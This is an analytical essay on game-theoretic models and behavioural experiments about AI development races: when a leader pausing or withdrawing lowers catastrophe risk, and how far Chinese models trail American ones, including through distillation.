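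More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state gains more from the same cut in safety. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They recall Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

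It is unclear how decisive a race for general AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be low when researchers have to search a wide range of ideas and high when they are improving an existing technology. If general AI comes mainly from larger versions of current models, the race is probably highly decisive, which is where Armstrong's results hold best. If it needs an unpredictable discovery, rushing does less to help a team win, and a leader that withdraws reduces the danger less.

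Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser affects safety, because each state bears less of the responsibility for its own precautions. These races are closer to the earlier case in which both A and B finish their systems, where A's withdrawal lowered the risk even though B changed nothing.

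A wide margin may not always make a race safer, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. In their model, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up, but when enmity is high, a larger gap increases the risk. If that is right, the first race in the table may be less reassuring when the country left in front faces a desperate enemy.

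### The number of competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool, more of it goes to speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

They also identify a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. When there are fewer firms, each expects to benefit from reaching general AI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that leaves such a crowded market makes itself little safer, but its departure could help bring the number of firms below the critical level.

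How much a firm's withdrawal helps may depend on where its chips and engineers go. Extra resources always bring general AI closer, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that better-funded firms may spend more on safety as well as speed when there are few competitors, but that the same resources would make the race more dangerous when there are many. A withdrawal may therefore do less harm if the firm's resources go to two remaining rivals than if they go to many.

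The model also gives some support to staying in the race. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should also slow down, and all of them may end up better off. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the small promise caused the leader to lose its place and made the outcome more dangerous. This is partly because the team with the highest score always wins in that model, so a small concession can change who wins.

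Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar choice. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to spend on research into more capable models. If all three race, each devotes 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from an illustrative scenario and does not present it as an estimate. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to 0.06% would lower the risk to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would.

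The closest equivalent to leaving is a race between two labs, which Gan puts at 53%. He assumes two labs carry the same total danger as three when they devote the same share to research, so this figure reflects weaker competition, not the removal of a dangerous project. In his calibrated cases, total risk also rises with the number of labs if each lab adds its own danger.

In Gan's model, when one of several evenly matched labs holds back slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They have a better chance of winning, but also more to lose from a catastrophe. They slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is large enough relative to what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and below this the rivals speed up. Gan's main example is exactly at the threshold, so the others don't respond if one lab holds back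 slightly, and they slow down only if it holds back a lot.

Competition can also lead firms to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms release AI products whose safety is uncertain. An advantage from moving first can make firms release too early, but they may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. If followers are waiting for the leader to test the technology and the leader withdraws, they don't get that information, and one of them has to go first or they all keep waiting.

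## Models in which rivals watch and respond

Unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, real developers can slow down, see what a rival does, and speed up again. In two newer models, a leader can gain by pausing even while its rival races, but in a third, no developer stops racing even though all of them could be ruined.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is a preprint of May 2026 by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six co-authors. Two of them, including Aguirre, are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Four quantities determine what each should do:

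- The capability gap (Δ) is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where a safe second place is as good as first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control (C) is how bad a catastrophe is compared with a safe victory, which is worth 1.
- Uncertainty (σ) reflects doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead counts.

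A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which lowers its capability by 0.15, but it can still win. Each state chooses only once, as in Armstrong's model, but the payoffs determine its best reply to either choice by its rival.

Suppose the two states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. One state's expected payoff is then:

| What the two states do | If C = 1 | If C = 3 |
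|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

When C = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. When C = 3, it is a trust dilemma. Each state does better by racing if its rival races and by pausing if its rival pauses, so a state races only because it fears the other will.

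In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival does best to carry on even when it sees the other side pause, whereas in a trust dilemma, good evidence of the pause is enough to make pausing the rival's best choice too. Much of the disagreement about one-sided restraint is about which of these games the United States and China are playing, and the answer depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be.

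### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

A lead changes the game again. Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas in their appendix give these ranges of C:

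| Lead (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

The figure of 1.35 is the point at which a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 should pause even though the laggard is racing. The general condition is:

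C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85. B is (1 − s)/σ, or 1.5. L, the frontrunner's chance of losing if both race, is 0.119. The right-hand side is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.119 − 1, or 1.35.

The frontrunner can accept a pause because it will probably still win. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to under 6%, since only a victory by the laggard is then dangerous. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses too and a 38% chance if it races against a paused frontrunner, so it races unless C is above 3.56.

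More uncertainty (σ) or a smaller prize (W) makes pausing easier. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the frontrunner's threshold from 1.35 to 0.70, and lowering W to 0.7 instead reduces it to 0.65.

These results assume that a state that pauses can still win, but a country that permanently limits itself to narrow AI cannot. If the laggard keeps racing, the risk stays at 15% and the frontrunner never gains by withdrawing, as with the unresponsive rival in the earlier calculation. If the laggard instead takes every precaution because it no longer faces competition, the risk falls to zero, but the frontrunner is certain to come second. With W = 1, the frontrunner would then prefer withdrawal to a mutual race only if C exceeded about 5. At that level, a pause would already have persuaded the laggard to pause too, so the frontrunner would have given up first place unnecessarily.

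### A leader that can stop and start again

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1, and the level it has reached is the safety threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and becomes more likely as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A follower adds no danger until it overtakes the leader.

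If the follower always races to catch up, the leader's best plan is to race to some chosen distance above the threshold, then pause until either safety research or the follower catches up. If the leader is already at that distance, it pauses at once. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much growth by waiting.

Suppose the leader is 2 units above the threshold and safety research advances by 0.4 units per period. The leader would have to wait 5 periods for the threshold to reach it. But a follower 1 unit behind draws level after 1 period, when both firms are still 1.6 units above the threshold. What happens next depends on the follower. To put illustrative numbers on this, let the chance of disaster be about 2% per period for each unit above the threshold. Over the 5 periods, the total risk is:

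| What the firms do | Risk over 5 periods |
|---|---|
| Both race | 30% |
| The leader stops for good and the follower races on | 23% |
| The leader pauses, and the follower pauses on drawing level | 10% |

The pause isn't safe even when both firms cooperate, because systems already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety research catches up. A leader that stops for good delays the frontier by only one period, the time the follower needs to close the gap. If the leader also switched off its existing general systems, as a strict narrow-only policy would require, the risk would fall from 23% to 22%. Most of the benefit comes from the follower's decision to pause.

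### Why pausing alone can pay

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's capability at a lower rate, β. A leader at the safety threshold can race, gaining one unit of capability per period, or it can advance only as fast as safety research does, gaining g units, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Each period of pacing therefore leaves the leader with 1 − g fewer units of capability and lowers its profits by a factor that depends on (1 − g)α, but it avoids the danger of racing. If that danger, expressed as a rate, is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader does better by pacing briefly than by racing, even against a rival that never slows down.

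If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), neither firm will pace for long, because racing is better for each whatever the other does. If the danger is between this boundary and the upper one, steady racing and steady pacing are both stable, much as in a trust dilemma. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

Their example from the middle range has a danger of 0.9 and a leader that starts at the threshold, 0.1 units ahead. If the leader paces until the follower draws level and both then pace, neither is ever in danger. If the follower races on instead, the leader has to resume racing without its lead. It then earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

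That loss is small only because the leader can resume. If the leader in the same example stopped permanently, kept selling its existing systems and earned nothing from narrow AI, it would get about 0.235 against a follower that kept racing. That is nearly a third less than it would get by racing. Even if the follower kept to the safety threshold, the leader would get only about 0.266. To match its payoff from racing, the leader would have to make up the difference with income from narrow AI.

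A firm that has stopped for good also loses its influence over its rival. Pacing can last because each firm expects that if it breaks the arrangement, the other will start racing. An actor that has closed its general AI programme can make that threat only if it can still restart the programme quickly. In a related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model stopping as irreversible and study how the race depends on the speed of monitoring and on each firm's beliefs about whether its opponent is rational.

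An actor that holds back might still help by moving its researchers to safety work. If that raised g from 0.4 to 0.5, the leader's wait in the earlier example would fall from 5 periods to 4 and the upper boundary from 1.2 to 1, so pausing would be worthwhile at a lower level of danger. But g is fixed in the model, and researchers without access to general systems might not raise it much.

### Hidden progress

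Companies usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider what happens if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of 1 − g for each period it goes unnoticed. It keeps that lead even if its rival then races too, so a longer delay makes secret racing more tempting.

By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.61 periods. If the danger is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. Above the upper boundary, secrecy doesn't matter, because a firm does better by holding back whatever its rival is hiding. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal research. Anthropic made a similar commitment in September.

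This makes inspections more useful to an actor that has paused than to one that has withdrawn. A firm that has paused can respond to bad news about its rival by speeding up. A country with no general AI programme has fewer ways to respond when it learns that it is falling behind. Inspections of its own laboratories could still help it by convincing the rival that the withdrawal is real.

### Restraint that lasts

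Gan's model of three labs comes closer to representing lasting restraint, because each lab keeps the same research share throughout. If one lab alone cut its share to 0.06%, it would reach the end of the modelled period after 69 months, and its rivals would reach it after about 20. By Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from a third to about 1%. The total risk of catastrophe would fall, but the lab's expected payoff would also fall by about a fifth. A lab that cared only about its own profits would therefore not cut its share alone, even after counting the loss of its own business in a catastrophe.

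Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and outside audits. The accord doesn't limit speed. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing harder, but the risk would still fall from 75% to 54%. In this model, a modest improvement by every lab reduces the risk slightly more than near-total restraint by one lab, which lowers it to 57%.

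*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. This points to another problem with stopping permanently. A leader may stay ahead if it only pauses briefly, but if it stops for good, the laggard will eventually catch up and no longer hold back.

An actor might give up a technology for good if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact can hold without an outside authority to enforce it. A country already behind in general AI might accept narrow AI on those terms, but that would be a bargain with the leader rather than one-sided restraint.

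### When shared ruin deters nobody

Tan's model starts later, when two states are both close to deploying general AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. The second gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a disaster cancels out, as it did with the unresponsive rival. With π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and V = 25, deploying first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −20. A state will deploy whenever V is above 12.5, although it expects to lose by doing so unless V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range in which states race towards an expected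 loss.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds its fire survives. There, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's result differs from those of the other two models because he assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys immediately and with the same chance of disaster. In Roussel's model, a frontrunner that pauses may still win safely, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, when the leader pauses, the frontier stops moving until the follower overtakes the leader. Because restraint changes the risk in both of these models, the size of the catastrophe matters in them but not in Tan's comparison. Tan draws a similar contrast with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the states choose before the race begins and, if misalignment would be harmful enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

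Tan's follower never gets another chance to win, so in that respect his model is closer to a permanent withdrawal than the other two are. But a rival with no competitor might take longer to deploy. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. Suppose the 80% chance of a safe system comes from two years of work. By his formula, a third year would raise it to about 91%. If withdrawal led the rival to spend that extra year, coming second would be worth about −9, slightly better than the −10 from deploying first. With D = 1,000, the values would be −89 and −190, so a larger catastrophe would now strengthen the case for restraint.

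Tan accepts that a state with reliable evidence that its rival is far from deployment could stop rushing and concentrate on safety. The suicide region is therefore a warning about the final stage of a close race, and is much less relevant to a decision made years earlier by a country with a comfortable lead.

He is also sceptical that a serious but survivable accident would slow the race, since it would only raise estimates of D. An accident could even speed up the race if each side believes its own system is safer. In the first example, suppose a state thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It would then deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to prevent the rival's system from coming first. By the same reasoning, a state that trusts its rival's safety work more than its own has a motive to withdraw, though few developers seem to think of their competitors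 that way.

### Numbers nobody has measured

A government can use the models to learn which assumptions favour restraint, but not which assumptions are true. No existing scale measures both AI capability and progress in safety, so nobody can say how far a company is above Fudenberg and Koh's threshold or how fast the threshold is rising.

The 15% risk in Roussel's model is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. These surveys show that many experts are worried, but they don't measure how much a particular precaution would reduce the risk. When Gan lowers his assumed risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. He fits the model to labs that spend half their computing power on research, a method that stops working when the assumed risk is below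 about 12%. The surveys of AI researchers he cites have medians of 5 to 10%, but those aren't estimates for a race at full speed.

C and W are harder still, because they depend on what leaders want. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up after the 2023 Bletchley summit. These are signs of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still fear coming second more than a catastrophe. Critics of a moratorium cite Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

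The calculations also treat each country as one player with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration faces an election every four years and may therefore choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. A rival deciding whether to match American restraint would have to guess what both the current president and the next one will do.

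## Experiments on races and on leading by example

The race models assume that developers weigh risk and reward correctly. Experiments can show how people respond when a competitor takes a risk or holds back, though participants are usually students or online volunteers playing for small sums.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers and asked each to play a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of stopping after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round,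 always more for Unsafe than for Safe.

Unsafe play could lead to a setback at the end, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players faced this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

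### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither of them. They expected players to take fewer risks when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it didn't. In a 10% version, added after they saw how the first players behaved, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so players did pay some attention to the risk.

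They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent's last choice. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have switched half the time would then switch about 65% of the time.

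This estimate depends on the statistical method. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout the game. It gives a coefficient of only 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than players responding to each other.

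The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate has the opposite sign, so those who were ahead took slightly more risks.

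### A player who always chooses Safe

The nearest thing to one-sided restraint in this game is to choose Safe in every round, whatever the opponent does. The rules determine what each player can then expect to earn. For a nine-round race in the 60% version, the figures are:

| Opponent's choices | Restrained player earns | Opponent earns on average | Opponent's risk of a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
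| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | 8.6 | 103 | 7% |
| Unsafe in every round | 5.4 | 49 | 60% |

An opponent who knows that the other player will always choose Safe does best by choosing Unsafe once, to get half a step ahead, and Safe from then on. This resembles the hopeful case in the example with A and B, in which B takes more care once A has withdrawn. But the restrained player earns only 8.6 points, while each player could have expected about 27 if both had always chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any version of the game, because a single Unsafe choice beats it.

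Coming second can be better than winning if winning is dangerous enough. In the 90% version, the only equilibrium strategy found is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, this leaves a player half a step behind for the whole race, but the player collects points every round and never risks a setback. This works only because the loser is exempt from the setback. A country that let its rival build general AI first would have no such protection if the rival lost control of it.

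By these calculations, the volunteers were not careful enough. If both players had followed the equilibrium strategy in the 90% version, they would never have chosen Unsafe, but the volunteers chose it more than half the time.

### Letting a rival draw ahead

Suppose a country slows down and its rival takes the lead. If governments behaved like these volunteers, the rival would have two reasons to be more careful, since it would see its competitor acting safely and would no longer be behind. But the country that slowed down would now be behind, and might be tempted to give up its policy. The experiment therefore gives some hope that the rival would respond to restraint, but also some reason to worry about whether the restraint would last.

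I put little weight on either conclusion. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the figures are associations, not effects of one round's choice on the next. Also, a player's carelessness could hurt only that player, so players had no reason to make the race safer for both sides, which is the usual purpose of restraint in AI.

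The players also differed from states and firms in that they had no voters or investors to answer to and were competing for £2. No one could leave the race. A player who always chose Safe still advanced at two thirds of the speed of one who always chose Unsafe, and so resembled a careful developer of general AI more than a country that builds only narrow systems.

### Leading by example when everyone shares the harm

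Economists have studied shared harm in another type of experiment, often with climate change in mind. One player moves first, and the others see that move before making their own. The first mover cannot reward or punish anyone and can influence the others only by example.

van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000), in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, used groups of five. In each round, every player divided 20 tokens between two projects. The first project paid its investor 0.7 per token but cost every member of the group 0.1, as pollution might. The second paid 0.4 and harmed nobody. A player who moved one token from the harmful project to the harmless one therefore lost 0.2, while the other four gained 0.1 each. If everyone chose the harmful project, each player earned 4, and if everyone chose the harmless one, each earned 8. But whatever the others did, a selfish player earned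 most by putting everything into the harmful project.

Leading by example is profitable in this game only if followers match more than half of the leader's withdrawal from the harmful project. Each token the leader withdraws lowers the leader's payoff by 0.2. If each of the four followers responds by withdrawing half a token, the leader gets 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 back and breaks even.

Followers respond to a leader's example, but not by much. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), 12 groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without. Followers put 13% less into the harmful project when a leader set a good example. Leaders benefited somewhat from this, but not enough to cover the cost of leading. The working-paper version put the reduction at 15% and found that groups earned more in total with a leader, even though the leader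 lost out.

In a group with the payoffs above, where everyone normally puts 16 tokens into the harmful project, a leader who withdrew all 16 would give up 3.2. If the followers responded by cutting their own investment by 13%, or about 2 tokens each, the leader would get back only about 0.8.

The size of the response matters for A and B too. If B was certain to build general AI, its risk had to fall by 30%, from 20% to 14%, before A's withdrawal did any good. A 13% reduction would only lower it to 17.4%. How people handle tokens in a laboratory is a poor guide to how a government would treat a catastrophic risk, but the comparison shows that a rival's response to restraint can be too small for the restraint to help.

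*Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011) later explained that the leaders in the 2003 experiment were working for the experimenters, who had told them to set very good examples. The result therefore shows how people respond to a good leader, but it doesn't show whether anyone would volunteer to be one.

### Whether a costly example works better

In their 2011 experiment, van der Heijden and Moxnes chose leaders at random from the players and let them make their own decisions. Nineteen groups of five played two versions of the game. In one, restraint reduced leaders' earnings as much as it did everyone else's. In the other, leaders earned more from the harmless project, so restraint did not reduce their earnings.

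Leaders set much better examples when restraint was free, putting an average of 10.6 tokens into the harmful project in the first ten rounds, against 14.8 when restraint was costly. Yet followers put in almost the same amount either way, 15.2 when it was free for leaders and 15.5 when it was costly. Van der Heijden and Moxnes conclude that followers respond more strongly to a given example if the leader has made a sacrifice. On that reading, a country that gave up a commanding lead in general AI would influence others more than one that was far behind and had little to lose. This is also a difficulty for anyone who argues, as Tegmark does, that a country loses little by abstaining, since rivals who believed this might not see abstention as much of a sacrifice. However, Tegmark's own argument doesn't depend on rivals being impressed.

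The same numbers could mean that followers paid little attention to what the leader did. Groups with more restrained leaders did not have more restrained followers in the first ten rounds, only in the last ten. Van der Heijden and Moxnes think that having a leader at all mattered more at first than how good an example the leader set.

They also found signs that the effect levels off, with very good examples producing little more restraint than ordinary ones. If that carried over to AI, a country that gave up general AI completely might sacrifice far more than one that only slowed down, yet get about the same response. The effect may also fade over time, since followers' investment in the harmful project rose to more than 17 tokens in the second half of the experiment. That is discouraging for a policy that would have to last for years, although twenty rounds in about an hour are weak evidence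 of how a government's views change over a decade.

### Leaders with some power over the others

In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) studied a related game in which players contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. Contributions rose when one member contributed first, and rose further when that member could exclude others. Whether one person led throughout or the members took turns made no significant difference.

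The nearest equivalent to exclusion for a state might be cutting a rival off from advanced chips or from the state's own markets. A country that builds only narrow AI could keep that power if it still controlled something its rival needed. A company that withdraws from the race usually has much less power over its competitors, because they can buy chips and find customers without its help.

Güth and colleagues also let groups decide whether to have a leader. Only a minority managed to appoint one, even though groups with leaders did much better. This suggests that people may fail to set up even an arrangement that would benefit all of them, although an actor doesn't need anyone's permission to hold back on its own.

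Van der Heijden and Moxnes cite an experiment by Gächter and Renner in which groups with a leader did not contribute significantly more than groups without one. Later studies have mostly found that leading by example has a positive effect, but several have found a weak effect or none.

A leader's restraint also changes followers' incentives less in these games than it would in an AI race. Followers gain 0.2 by moving a token into the harmful project whether or not the leader holds back, but a leader that abandons general AI gives its rivals a chance to get there first. Followers in the games also see exactly what the leader has done before they choose, while a government could not be so sure what a rival's laboratories had done.

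## Whether a leader's withdrawal slows its followers

In the laboratory games, a leader could influence its followers only by setting an example. AI companies that trail the leader also depend on it for model answers to train on and proven methods to copy. If the leader withdraws, they lose that help and may slow down even if its example doesn't influence them. But they also compete with the leader for engineers, chips and investment, and would speed up if enough of these moved to them.

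Most of the evidence concerns American and Chinese companies. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compiled the main estimates to examine what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. It concluded that the United States could slow down and still keep more of its lead than many people think. That conclusion covers slower development and later releases. Giving up general AI for good is different, because the country's followers lose its help but have all the time they need to pass it.

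### What followers take from the leader

ChinaTalk calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to meet less wind. The best documented form is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate in April that Anthropic had detected three Chinese firms running over 16 million such exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

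Distillation saves the most computing power when the original model needed a lot of it to learn. American companies now use more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A follower can train on the successful attempts and skip many of the failures. But the size of the follower's model limits how much it can learn this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

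Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. Specialised systems can be copied too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But a copier still has to work out which ideas matter and then train a new model for perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing.

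Training materials also get cheaper for companies that wait. Leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores it. ChinaTalk reports that sellers often offer the same material more widely months later at a much lower price. Spies may steal a model, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Companies also learn what to work on from a leader's success. According to an unnamed source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT.

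A leader that withdraws can close only some of these channels. It can take its models off the market, but rivals keep the answers they have already collected from them and the knowledge that large language models work. Withdrawal by one firm also has less effect than withdrawal by a whole country. If Anthropic alone stopped, Chinese developers could still query OpenAI's models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

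The best Chinese AI models are usually said to trail the best American ones by seven months. That figure is an average from Epoch AI, a research institute whose Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch measured how long it had been since the top American score was no higher than the top Chinese score that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

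Epoch's data for this figure end in December 2025, and later estimates disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. CAISI, an American government testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a steady gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing. NDTV reports that the institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

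The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends partly on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did much worse at abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. Moonshot, another Chinese company, says its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, but a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

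Public release dates may also understate the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's author personally estimates that this adds two months. In November, after Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies had made distillation harder, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

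### How much of the followers' pace is borrowed

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies would be about 13 months behind leading American labs without distillation, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. The institute calculated the 13 months from that advantage and from how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past. It based the 6.5 months on the few available experiments, including those with DeepSeek-R1.

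80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The arithmetic is consistent. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months, then a fourfold increase, which is two doublings, is worth 6.5 months.

The 13-month estimate depends heavily on the assumed 16-fold gap in computing power. Epoch uses a tenfold gap, which at the same rate would give a lead of about 11 months. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. That ratio of just over five would give a lead of about eight months. National totals are probably a worse guide than the computing power the leading labs can use. But if the lower ratio were right, Chinese models would be performing almost exactly as their computing power predicts,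 and little would remain to be explained by distillation.

The 6.5-month figure is no more certain. Epoch also thinks that distillation could help as much as having several times the computing power, but it calls the evidence patchy and relies partly on the same DeepSeek experiments, so it doesn't provide independent support. In those experiments, the savings in computing power were enormous in mathematics but much smaller on a science test. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, though the Hindustan Times article starts from a gap of only three to six months.

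Others think distillation matters less. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported had a very mixed effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a stronger model's outputs gives a new model a good start, but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without it.

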